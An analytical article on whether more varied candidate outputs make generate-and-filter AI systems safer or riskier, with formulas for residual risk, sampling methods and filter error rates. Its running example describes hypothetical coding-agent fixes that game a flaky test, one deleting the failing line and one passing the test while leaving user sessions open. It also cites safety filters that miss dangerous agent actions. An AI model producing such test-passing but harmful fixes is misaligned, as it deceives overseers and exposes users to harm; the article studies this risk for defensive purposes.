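# Does a wider range of candidates make a generate-and-filter AI system safer or riskier?

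## Generating many candidates and filtering them

A generate-and-filter AI system produces several possible answers to one request and uses a check to decide which to use. This suits language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they choose their words partly at random. The same request can produce two different answers, and one may be better. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several industrial uses. Anthropic's Claude 4 had a "high compute" mode that generated many answers and returned the one with the highest score, and AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system, filtered its programs by running them against test cases. Developers also use generate-and-filter systems for safety, with a check for danger instead of quality.

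The range of answers matters because almost every such check makes mistakes. A more varied set can include an excellent answer that a narrower set would have lacked, but it can also include a strange and dangerous one that the check lets through.

### One task, from request to output

*Worktrees*, a manual page for the AI code editor Cursor, gives a typical request, "fix the flaky logout test". A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the code. The developer can send that request to three language models at once. Each model works in its own copy of the project, and none of their changes reach the main copy until the developer chooses one version.

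Suppose a few runs of the models produce four fixes. The real fault is that the test checks the screen before the logout has finished. Fix A correctly makes the test wait for the logout. Fix B adds a half-second pause, so the test fails less often. Fix C deletes the line that sometimes fails. Fix D rewrites the logout code so that it shows the "logged out" page at once and never ends the session on the server. With Fix D, the test passes every time, but anyone who has copied the user's session token (the string that identifies the logged-in user to the server) can still use the account after the user logs out.

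Each of these fixes is a *candidate*, an answer or action that the system generates and may or may not use. The four together are the *pool*, the set of candidates for one task. The *proposal distribution* gives the probability that the generator will produce each possible candidate, before any filtering. It is narrow if the generator produces some version of fix B nine times in ten, and wide if the generator spreads its attempts over A, B, C, D and fixes nobody has thought of. "Varied" or "diverse" candidates are those produced by a wide distribution.

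The *filter* is whatever selects the candidate the system uses. It can be a test, a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories such as safe and unsafe), a reward model (a model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer), a vote or a person. If the filter is the project's own test suite, run many times, it rejects B and passes A, C and D. An assistant that then picks one of the three at random has a one-in-three chance of using the good fix and a one-in-three chance of leaving accounts open.

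A filter can choose a good candidate only if the pool contains one. *Coverage* is the probability that it contains at least one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the coverage of N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises quickly with N. Real coverage rises more slowly because nearly every attempt fails on some tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model, on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. On average, the model solves a problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The filter must also pick a good candidate from the pool. With many more attempts, coverage reaches 98% on MATH, but the accuracy of a majority vote over the same model's answers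 stays near 43%.

Sometimes none of the candidates is good. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, for which coding agents had submitted six fixes, or "patches", none of which worked. Some repaired one half of the fault, some the other half, and the rest added tests or comments. The paper's program, PatchFusion, cut the patches into pieces and combined the two partial repairs that recurred. This goes beyond filtering because the patch that worked was not one of the candidates.

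### The two errors of a filter

A filter's *miss rate* is the share of harmful or wrong candidates that it lets through, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good candidates that it blocks. The *harm share* is the share of candidates that are harmful before filtering. The *residual risk* is the probability that the candidate the system finally uses is harmful.

Suppose a coding assistant writes 1,000 fixes, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are good. The harm share is 2%. If the filter passes 2 of the harmful fixes and blocks 49 of the good ones, its miss rate is 10% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. That leaves 933 fixes, 2 of them harmful. If the assistant uses one of these at random, the residual risk is about 0.2%.

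The miss rate is the share of all bad candidates that pass the filter, while the residual risk is the share of passing candidates that are bad. They are easy to confuse because both count the bad candidates that got through, and published figures come in both forms. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) plots, for each model, the accuracy of the programs that passed a set of tests. A reader can't calculate the miss rate from that accuracy without knowing how many wrong programs the tests rejected.

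The phrase "false positive" is even more confusing, because two bodies of research use it in opposite senses. Work on verifiers (filters that check whether an answer is correct) treats acceptance as the positive result, so for Dorner and colleagues a false positive is an incorrect answer that the filter accepts. Work on safety classifiers treats an alarm as the positive result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a filter for the actions of the company's coding agent blocked 0.4% of harmless actions (the false-positive rate) and let through 17% of a sample of 52 dangerous ones (the false-negative rate). A reader used to the verifier papers would take the 0.4% to be the share of dangerous actions that the filter missed.

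| Event | Verifier research | Safety-classifier research | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter passes a wrong or harmful candidate | false positive | false negative | miss |
| The filter blocks a good candidate | false negative | false positive | false alarm |

Most published results are easy to convert into a false-alarm rate and a miss rate. For example, *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that screens conversations. With its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it catches 93.2% of harmful responses and 78.6% of harmful requests, so its miss rates are 6.8% and 21.4% respectively.

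### Kinds of filter

An *accept-or-reject filter* judges each candidate alone and passes or blocks it. Trae, ByteDance's coding agent, has one as an early stage. ByteDance says the system runs regression tests (which check that what worked before still works) on every candidate patch and drops those that fail. It acknowledges that an incorrect patch can pass every test and a correct one can fail some. If every candidate fails, Trae keeps them all for the next stage. This is sensible where a doubtful fix is better than none, but it would be a poor rule for a filter meant to stop harm. A few accept-or-reject filters make no mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of the proof checker, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but most tasks have no equivalent.

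Other filters compare candidates with one another. In *best-of-N*, the system generates N candidates and uses the one with the highest *proxy score*, a number the filter assigns as an imperfect stand-in for a candidate's true value. *Selection pressure* is how strongly the filter favours high-scoring candidates over typical ones. It grows with N, since the top score out of 400 is more extreme than the top score out of four. Cursor offers something similar, in which several agents complete the same task and a judging model evaluates all the solutions and recommends one. According to a reply on the company's forum, the judge examines the logic of each solution against the existing code and does not specifically optimize for size, style or cost. Whether fix D wins would depend on whether that examination covers the open session. Plain best-of-N also always returns a candidate, even when all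 of them are bad.

A majority vote needs no score. The system groups the candidates that agree and uses one from the largest group. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes a selector of this kind in which patches that came with a new test kept losing to patches without one, because test code varies more from attempt to attempt and so split the vote into small groups. Voting works against any unusual patch, whether harmful or brilliant, because it gets only one vote. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since several attempts can produce the same plausible but incorrect fix, which *EGSS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, calls a consensus error.

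The last kind of filter is a person. In its guide to Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI recommends generating several responses to the same task and picking the best, or combining parts of them. Cursor's command for comparing models also leaves the choice to the developer. Both companies call this "best of N", although a person chooses and there may be no score. People seem to review an agent's plans more closely than its individual steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single step.

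Working systems often apply these filters in sequence. R&D World reports that Anthropic achieved an 82% score on a 500-problem coding benchmark in 2025 by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding the patches that broke visible regression tests, and using an internal scoring model to select from the rest.

### Wrong answers and harmful ones

A candidate is wrong if it fails at the task, as fix C does. It is harmful if it would do damage when the system uses it, whether or not it also does the task. Fix D is harmful even though it stops the test from failing.

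Published figures can combine wrong candidates with harmful ones. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models write patches for six complex security holes. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known route of attack and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. Wheeler relays their results in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. Among fixes that needed non-trivial changes in several places, 26.0% succeeded and 53.9% left the hole open, added a new one, or both. The 53.9% figure does not separate patches that are merely wrong, because they leave the hole open, from harmful ones that add another.

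Wheeler also reports objections to the study. It covered only complex vulnerabilities, some of its prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and a later review found that 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the task, excluding cases that seemed to use the official fix. Blocking one attack is easier than blocking every way to exploit a vulnerability, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

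Most experiments on generate-and-filter systems measure only wrong answers. Iyengar's benchmarks cover mathematics, science questions and code, while Dorner and colleagues use only mathematics benchmarks. The algebra carries over to harm well enough, since it needs only two classes of candidate and a filter that sometimes confuses them, but the measured rates may not carry over. Applying those rates to harmful candidates is an inference and needs to be labeled as one wherever it occurs.

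The inference could fail in several ways. Harmful answers are mostly rare, while wrong ones are common, so researchers know far less about how filters treat harmful ones. Anthropic had only 52 real cases to compare with 10,000 routine actions. A filter that works well on one kind of answer can also be useless on the other. The logout test catches B, which is merely wrong, but it doesn't check sessions. Finally, Iyengar counts using no candidate as a failure, as anyone measuring accuracy would, but it is usually the safe outcome when the concern is harm.

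Stroebl and colleagues partly close the gap by penalizing errors. Their scoring gives 1 point for a correct program and deducts between 0 and 8 for a wrong one that passes the tests. They note that the right penalty could be high in security work, where attackers may exploit a bug. But every such wrong program in a given run gets the same penalty, even though C and D would not do equal harm.

### Two claims about variety

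One argument for variety is that a wider range of candidates is more likely to include a good one. Different coding agents fix overlapping but distinct sets of bugs. On one 500-bug benchmark, Yang and colleagues report, the best single system fixed 396 bugs and the pool as a whole fixed 443. The second figure counts every bug for which the pool had a correct fix, whether or not a filter would have picked it. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) measured accuracy after selection, which is more relevant here. Its sampling method makes one model's outputs more diverse, and over 20 combinations of model and benchmark it raised average accuracy by 4.28% with best-of-N and by 3.15% with a weighted majority vote. Supporters can also argue that variety helps safety, because a system with several good candidates can use a stricter filter. If the filter blocks one by mistake, others remain.

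The opposing claim is that each additional candidate gives the filter another chance to err. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the next attempt may produce a correct program or a wrong one that passes. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a rare dangerous candidate. If one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous, a pool of 100 independent candidates has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, by the same formula used for coverage. Adding more filters of the same type may not help much, since their errors overlap. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark got past at least six of eight language-model judges.

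In both arguments, it is easy to confuse the number of candidates with their variety. A hundred near-copies of fix B make a large pool with hardly any variety. Adding a second model does not guarantee variety either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies but tend to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. Widening the proposal distribution changes what a pool of any given size is likely to contain. It could raise the harm share, or lower it if the generator's most likely answer was bad. It could also produce candidates unlike any the filter's designers had considered, for which the measured miss rate may no longer hold.

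## Three ways to make candidates more diverse

A developer can get more diverse candidates in three ways. The simplest is to draw more of them from the same generator. The second is to *widen* the proposal distribution by raising the temperature (a setting explained below), varying the prompt or adding other models. The third is to *space out* the pool, which makes its candidates less alike without changing the probabilities for any one candidate taken alone. All three are called "more diversity", but they change the risk by very different amounts.

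In the logout test, suppose the generator produces the correct fix (A) 20% of the time, the half-second pause (B) 60%, the deleted line (C) 15%, and the fix that leaves sessions open (D) 5%. The table starts with four independent attempts and shows one change at a time. The wider distribution in the third row is A 25%, B 45%, C 20% and D 10%.

| Change | Chance that the pool contains A | Chance that it contains D | Average number of D's |
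|---|---|---|---|
| None (four attempts) | 59% | 19% | 0.2 |
| Eight attempts | 83% | 34% | 0.4 |
| Four attempts, wider distribution | 68% | 34% | 0.4 |
| Four attempts, spaced out | 80% | 20% | 0.2 |

The third row depends on where the extra probability goes. If widening had moved probability from B to A alone, it would have added no danger.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called the softmax then gives a token with score u the probability exp(u/t) divided by the sum of exp(u/t) over all tokens, where t is the *temperature*. The program picks a token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

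A temperature of t raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/t. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% at temperature 1. The first is 900 times as likely as the last. At temperature 2, that ratio falls to the square root of 900, which is 30, and the probabilities become 73.3%, 24.3% and 2.4%, making the rarest token 24 times as likely as before. At temperature 0.5, the rarest token's probability is about one in 800,000.

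The softmax gives every token some probability, including those that make no sense in context, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, called these tokens the "unreliable tail". Each of these tens of thousands of tokens is unlikely, but together they come up too often. When the researchers sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the text drifted into nonsense. Even if the tail holds only 0.1% of the probability at each step, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one token from it.

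Their remedy was *nucleus sampling*, also called top-p. The program sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps them until their total probability reaches a chosen value p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens, which can be too few when many continuations are reasonable and too many when only one is.

With p set to 0.98, the program discards the third token in the example because the first two total 99.9%. At temperature 2, the first two total only 97.6%, so the program keeps the third, which has 2.4%. If the program applies the temperature before the cutoff, raising the temperature can therefore bring back tokens that the cutoff would otherwise remove.

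*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has some chance of occurring in the true distribution, the one the model is trained to imitate. This guarantees plausibility, but plausible text can still be dangerous. Fix D is ordinary code, and each of its tokens may be quite likely given the ones before it. Nucleus sampling would exclude a danger that begins with a bizarre token, but there is no particular reason to expect it to exclude D.

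### Prompts, other models and earlier answers

Many developers can no longer use these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells them to remove the same three settings. It also tells them to remove the option to request several candidates at once, so they have to send the request again to get more candidates. People who run a downloadable model themselves still control how it samples, but everyone else has to widen the distribution by changing the prompt or the model.

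*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) describes two ways to make candidates more diverse through prompting. DIV-SE prompts the model to solve the problem using different approaches. PlanSearch, a method for programming tasks, has the model write varied observations about the problem, then write code from each one.

When the candidates come from several models, the pool's harm share is the average of the models' harm shares, weighted by the number of candidates from each. If half the candidates come from a model with a harm share of 0.1% and half from one with 0.9%, the pool's share is 0.5%. Adding a safer model therefore widens the distribution and makes the average candidate safer.

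A developer can also show the model its earlier answers and ask for something different. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) counted the distinct solution paths that a model found for one problem. The count levelled off at 11 as the researchers drew more independent attempts, but asking for 5 or 10 different paths in one response turned up strategies that those attempts had missed.

Asking a model for a candidate that differs from its earlier ones is a form of widening, although it resembles spacing out the pool, because each new candidate has different probabilities from the first. A model that has already written A, B and C, and must now write something else, may have few options left besides D. The extra variety doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three models did better on competition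 mathematics with a majority vote over independent attempts than with attempts that built on earlier ones.

### Measuring diversity

*Token entropy* measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all tokens, in bits. In the three-token example, it doubles from 0.48 bits at temperature 1 to 0.96 at temperature 2. Deleting the rarest token at temperature 1 lowers it only to 0.47, so entropy barely reflects the unlikely tokens that might begin a dangerous answer. Differences in wording also raise entropy, so a generator that writes fix B with fifty different variable names has high entropy even though it proposes only one fix.

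Measuring distance in meaning avoids most of that problem. A program converts each candidate into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then averages the distance over all pairs of candidates. However, this measure can miss a small edit with large consequences. Fix D and a safe version that also ends the session might differ by a single line, so their embeddings would be close together. Averaging also dilutes outliers, since one strange candidate in a pool of 16 affects only 15 of the 120 pairs.

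The number of distinct solutions is the easiest measure to interpret. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) had a model give five answers to each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. In 87.54% of these five-answer pools, all the answers were the same. A filter could have corrected a wrong first answer in only 3.03% of pools, because in the rest either the first answer was right or all five were wrong. For the same model on a programming benchmark, the figure was 11.7%.

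Whether two candidates count as distinct depends on the rule for grouping them. Nearly every program is distinct if the rule compares program text, but fixes A, C and D are the same if it compares test results, because all three pass. Five identical multiple-choice answers may also come from five different lines of reasoning. Counting distinct solutions also ignores frequency, so the count is two both for a pool with fifteen copies of B and one of D and for a pool with eight of each.

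### Spacing out the pool

*Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) shows how to make a language model's candidates less alike without changing the probability of any of them. The method gives every possible answer a stretch of a line from 0 to 1, as long as the answer's probability. The possible first tokens divide the line between them, the possible second tokens divide each of those stretches, and so on. A random point on the line then picks each answer with exactly the probability the model gives it.

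In the version that *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found most effective for coverage, the program draws four candidates by placing four points a quarter of the line apart and sliding them all by the same random amount. Any point that runs off the end re-enters at the start. Each point is equally likely to land anywhere, so each candidate keeps its usual distribution, but the four points stay evenly spaced. In the logout example, suppose each fix occupies one unbroken stretch of the line. Fix A's stretch is 0.2 long and the points are 0.25 apart, so A appears once in 80% of pools and never more than once. Fix B always appears two or three times, whereas with independent attempts all four candidates would be B in 13% of pools.

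Li and colleagues matched the coverage of independent attempts with 25–47% fewer candidates on four kinds of puzzle. Accuracy after filtering can improve too. In *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024) combined an earlier form of the method with a majority vote and raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

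Spacing out the pool doesn't change the expected number of harmful candidates. Let h be the harm share and N the size of the pool, and let Xᵢ be 1 if candidate i is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The average value of each Xᵢ is h, because spacing out the pool leaves each candidate's own distribution unchanged. The number of harmful candidates is X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on one another, so the expected number is N × h. An accept-or-reject filter evaluates each candidate separately, so the expected number of harmful candidates that pass is N × h × the miss rate, whether or not the pool is spaced out.

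How the harmful candidates cluster does change. With a harm share of 1% and 16 candidates, the expected number is always 0.16. If all 16 are copies of one draw, 1% of pools contain 16 harmful candidates and the rest contain none. If the draws are independent, 14.9% of pools contain at least one. If the spacing is perfect, 16% contain exactly one and no pool contains two. Compared with independent draws, spacing slightly raises the chance that a pool contains something harmful, but it prevents the repeats that could win a majority vote.

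The benefit for good candidates is much larger. Li and colleagues prove that if a single attempt succeeds with probability p, no method that keeps each candidate's distribution can achieve a coverage above N × p (or above 1) in N attempts. Independent attempts fall furthest short of that limit when N is about 1/p, where their coverage is roughly 63% and perfect spacing would reach 100%. Because independent attempts hardly ever find something very rare twice, spacing adds almost nothing to the chance of finding a danger that turns up once in 10,000 attempts, but it adds a lot for a good solution that turns up once in 16.

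A weakness of real methods is that they space candidates by their opening words. Vilnis and colleagues treat two texts as close if they share a long beginning, so two versions of fix D with different opening comments could be far apart on the line and end up in the same pool. Li and colleagues used small models and short symbolic answers, and they say that longer reasoning would need a way to recognize solutions that are equivalent in meaning. The expected number of harmful candidates stays the same however the stretches are arranged, but perfect spacing of the harmful ones is unlikely in practice.

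### Usefulness and danger on two bell curves

Drawing more candidates and widening the distribution can both improve the best candidate. To compare their risks, suppose each candidate has a usefulness score and a danger score, and the two are unrelated. Both scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate is dangerous if its danger score exceeds 4.

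The expected usefulness of the best of 16 candidates is 1.77. Widening both curves by 25% multiplies every draw by 1.25, so the expected best also rises by 25%, to 2.21. The danger threshold stays at 4, which is now 4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2 standard deviations from the average. On a bell curve, 0.0032% of draws lie beyond 4 standard deviations and 0.069% lie beyond 3.2, so dangerous candidates become about 22 times as common. The increase is this large because the height of the curve is proportional to exp(−x²/2), which falls by a larger factor with each further standard deviation. The curve is about 18 times as high at 3.2 as at 4.

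Drawing 45 candidates instead of 16, without changing the curves, also brings the expected best to 2.21. The chance per candidate stays at 0.0032%, but there are 2.8 times as many candidates.

| Pool | Expected usefulness of the best | Chance that one candidate is dangerous | Pools with a dangerous candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 candidates | 1.77 | 0.0032% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 16 candidates, both curves 25% wider | 2.21 | 0.069% | 1 in 90 |
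| 45 candidates | 2.21 | 0.0032% | 1 in 700 |

For the same gain, widening creates almost eight times as many dangerous candidates as drawing more. The difference in residual risk can be even greater. If the filter always picks the most useful candidate, and usefulness is unrelated to danger, its pick is no more likely to be dangerous than any other candidate. The residual risk is therefore 0.0032% with either 16 or 45 candidates, but 0.069% after widening. The extra exposure from a larger pool matters when the filter tends to favour dangerous candidates.

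### Changing the assumptions

Drawing more candidates adds less danger than widening the distribution only when dangerous candidates are rare. Widening by 25% multiplies the danger by about 110 if the threshold is 5 standard deviations out, by 6 at 3 standard deviations, and by 2.4 at 2 standard deviations. Drawing 45 candidates multiplies it by 2.8. The two methods add the same danger at a threshold of about 2.2 standard deviations, where 1.4% of candidates are dangerous before either change. Above that rate, widening adds fewer dangerous candidates than drawing more does.

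The tails also don't have to be normal. Suppose both usefulness and danger follow a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation but tails that thin out more slowly. A danger 4 standard deviations out then starts at 0.17% per candidate, 55 times the normal figure, and widening by 25% multiplies it by only 3.1. Matching the gain in usefulness by drawing more candidates instead takes about 32 of them and doubles the exposure, so drawing more is still safer, but narrowly. If the tails are heavier still, with the probability of exceeding a value inversely proportional to the cube of that value, both methods roughly double the exposure and drawing more is no longer safer. We would need very large samples to tell which shape is right, because the curves differ most where there are fewest observations.

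Danger may also spread less than usefulness does. If widening leaves the danger curve unchanged, it is the better choice, because it improves the best candidate without adding exposure. But if the danger curve widens by more than only about 7%, 45 ordinary candidates are safer than 16 from the wider distribution. Experiments are needed to measure how much it widens. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the average rate of harmful responses from two older models stayed roughly flat except at the highest temperatures.

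Finally, a change meant to increase the spread can move the average. If a prompt that asks for unconventional fixes widens the spread of usefulness by 25% but lowers its average by half a standard deviation, the expected best of 16 is 1.71, slightly worse than before. If a prompt raises the average danger by half a standard deviation without widening the spread, a danger at 4 becomes seven times as common. A prompt can also make candidates safer on average. Telling the model to leave the logout code alone might lower the average danger by one standard deviation, which would cancel the effect of a 25% widening.

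Temperature can also change how useful the candidates are on average. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends keeping it at 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause repetitive loops or worse results in mathematics and reasoning. Lowering the temperature of those models for safety could therefore make candidates less useful on average as well as less varied, and a developer would have to measure both effects.

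## Filters that accept or reject

With an accept-or-reject filter, three numbers determine the residual risk on a given task: the harm share q, the miss rate m and the pass rate a (the share of good candidates that the filter passes, or one minus the false-alarm rate). Widening the proposal distribution can change all three, while drawing more candidates from the same generator doesn't change any of them.

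### The residual-risk formula

A candidate has probability q × m of being harmful and passing, and probability (1 − q) × a of being good and passing. If the system picks at random among the candidates that pass, Bayes' rule gives the probability that its pick is harmful:

residual risk = qm / (qm + (1 − q)a)

Take a filter that passes 95% of good candidates.

| Harm share | Miss rate | Residual risk |
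|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1% | 20% | 1 in 470 |

If widening the distribution raises the harm share from 0.1% to 1%, the residual risk rises about tenfold. If the new candidates are also unusual enough to raise the filter's miss rate to 20%, the risk rises to about forty times its original level. A developer who measured the filter only before the change would expect the tenfold rise and underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

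The formula is simpler in odds. Before filtering, the odds that a candidate is harmful are q to 1 − q. The filter multiplies those odds by m/a, which is 1/19 in the first two rows of the table. When harm is rare, the residual risk is therefore almost proportional to both the harm share and the miss rate. The pass rate matters less over the usual range. At the same miss rate, blocking half of the good candidates instead of 5% slightly less than doubles the risk.

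When most candidates are bad, a filter that rarely accepts a bad one can still accept more bad candidates than good ones. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a checker that accepts 90% of correct conclusions about a program's security and only 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of the proposed conclusions are correct, only 47.6% of the accepted conclusions are correct.

A filter can raise the risk if m is larger than a. In the logout example, the fix that leaves sessions open (D) makes up 5% of the candidates, and the half-second pause (B), the only fix that the tests block, makes up 60%. Every D passes the tests, but only 35 of every 95 harmless fixes do, so D makes up 12.5% of the fixes that pass. A developer who cared only about avoiding open sessions would do better to pick a fix at random without running the tests.

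### Resampling until something passes

Many systems keep generating candidates until one passes. On a given task, the extra computing time does not change the residual risk, although it may seem to make the system safer.

On each attempt, a harmful candidate passes with probability qm, a good one passes with probability (1 − q)a, or the filter blocks the candidate with probability b. The system reaches attempt k only if the filter has blocked the first k − 1 candidates, so the probability of finishing there is b^(k−1) × qm with a harmful candidate and b^(k−1) × (1 − q)a with a good one. The ratio of harmful to good is the same for every k because b^(k−1) cancels, so summing over any number of attempts doesn't change it.

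In the logout example, D makes up one in eight of the fixes that pass, whatever the limit on attempts. With a limit of one attempt, the assistant uses D on 5% of occasions and finds no passing fix on 60%. With a limit of four, it uses D on 10.9% and finds no passing fix on 13%. Without a limit, it uses D on 12.5%. More attempts expose the user to more harm in total because the assistant finds a passing fix more often, but they don't make each fix it returns any riskier.

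### The ceiling on success

The same reasoning limits accuracy. Let p be the probability that one candidate is correct, and now let m be the miss rate for wrong candidates. A candidate then passes with probability s = pa + (1 − p)m. Iyengar proves that a system that draws N candidates and picks at random among those that pass succeeds with probability

(pa/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, pa/s, is the share of passing candidates that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the probability that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The product therefore approaches pa/s but can't exceed it.

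The table assumes a generator that is right 20% of the time and a filter that passes 90% of correct candidates. In the third column, the filter rejects every wrong candidate. In the last two columns, it passes 10% of them.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success, no misses | Success, 10% misses | Wrong candidate used, 10% misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 14% |
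| 4 | 59% | 55% | 48% | 22% |
| 16 | 97% | 96% | 69% | 31% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 31% |

With one or two candidates, the imperfect filter does about as well as the one that never misses. Iyengar proves this in general. The two filters lead to different picks only if a wrong candidate passes the imperfect one, and the probability of that is at most N × (1 − p) × m. With a miss rate of 1% and five candidates, misses can therefore lower the success rate by at most 5 percentage points. With many candidates, the ceiling limits the success rate.

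Two filters can have the same success rate but differ in how much harm they allow. With one candidate, the imperfect filter has the same success rate as the perfect one, but it lets the system use a wrong answer on 8% of tasks. The perfect filter would have left those tasks with no answer, which Iyengar also counts as a failure. Even with one candidate, 31% of the answers the system uses are wrong.

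The formula assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, so it doesn't cover a pool full of near-copies. It also applies to one task at a time, and miss rates vary between tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and found that the public tests had a miss rate of zero on most tasks and a high miss rate on a few. The ceiling is therefore 100% on most of the tasks that the model can solve at all and much lower on the others.

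### Flipping a grader's verdicts

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, made a filter less accurate by a known amount and measured the damage. A small model with a billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions. A grading program checked each one against the correct answer and marked it pass or fail, and Hou then reversed each verdict with a fixed probability. The system used an answer whose final verdict was a pass.

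| Filter | Accuracy with 32 answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| No filter, one answer | 20.9% |

A perfect grader reaches the coverage of the pool. A grader with 10% of its verdicts flipped loses more than two-fifths of the possible gain. If the model had solved every question 20.9% of the time, the success formula would predict about 70% accuracy for this grader, but the measured figure is lower because the questions vary in difficulty. When only one of the 32 answers is correct, the grader passes about three wrong ones on average, and the system picks the correct answer only about 27% of the time. A majority vote, which needs no grader, scored 45.5%, well above the grader with 30% of its verdicts flipped.

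Hou also tried a filter that checked only whether the answer had the required format. It checked the format accurately but scored 21.3%, hardly better than no filter.

The same noisy grader did much less damage when Hou used it to train the model. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that a perfect grader gave, compared with 57% for selection. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out, whereas a filter judges each output by only a few verdicts. This result may not apply to real graders, because their mistakes are rarely random. Several judges may share the same errors, and averaging doesn't remove those.

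### The ROC curve

The tests in the logout example either pass or fail a fix, but most classifiers and reward models produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold a candidate must reach. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the pass rate for good candidates against the miss rate at every threshold. It runs from the origin, where the strictest threshold passes nothing and both rates are zero, to the opposite corner, where the most lenient threshold passes everything. A filter that scores at random produces a straight diagonal line between these two points.

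The filter multiplies the odds of harm by m/a, and a/m is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the chosen point on this curve. A stricter threshold lowers the residual risk only if it makes that line steeper, which requires the miss rate m to fall by a larger factor than the pass rate a.

A stricter threshold also requires more attempts. If a share s of candidates passes, each passing candidate takes 1/s attempts on average. Iyengar's study of a coding agent's attempts at 492 real software issues, with a language model judging the patches, gives some support to the argument that variety allows stricter filtering. With a single attempt per issue, requiring a score of 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there were no others to use instead. Iyengar's method for planning a budget from a small trial set no filter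 for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. A developer worried about harm would keep the filter even for a single attempt and accept fewer fixes.

Dorner and colleagues work out what happens when the threshold keeps getting stricter. As the chosen point slides towards the origin, the line from the origin to that point approaches the slope of the curve itself at the origin. Call that slope g. If a fraction p of candidates is correct, the accuracy of the answers that pass approaches

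gp / (gp + 1 − p)

With p at 20%, a slope of 9 limits accuracy to 69%, and a slope of 36 limits it to 90%. Perfect accuracy requires the curve to start above the origin or rise vertically from it. The curve starts above the origin if some threshold passes some correct answers and no wrong ones. The same slope sets the limit for best-of-N.

Small budgets correspond to lenient thresholds, which are at the opposite end of the curve from the origin, and the curve's shape there is almost no guide to its slope at the origin. Here are two filters that agree at a lenient threshold, with 20% of candidates correct.

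| Filter and threshold | Pass rate | Miss rate | Accuracy of answers that pass | Attempts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters, lenient | 90% | 30% | 43% | 2.4 |
| First filter, strict | 30% | 10% | 43% | 7 |
| Second filter, strict | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15 |

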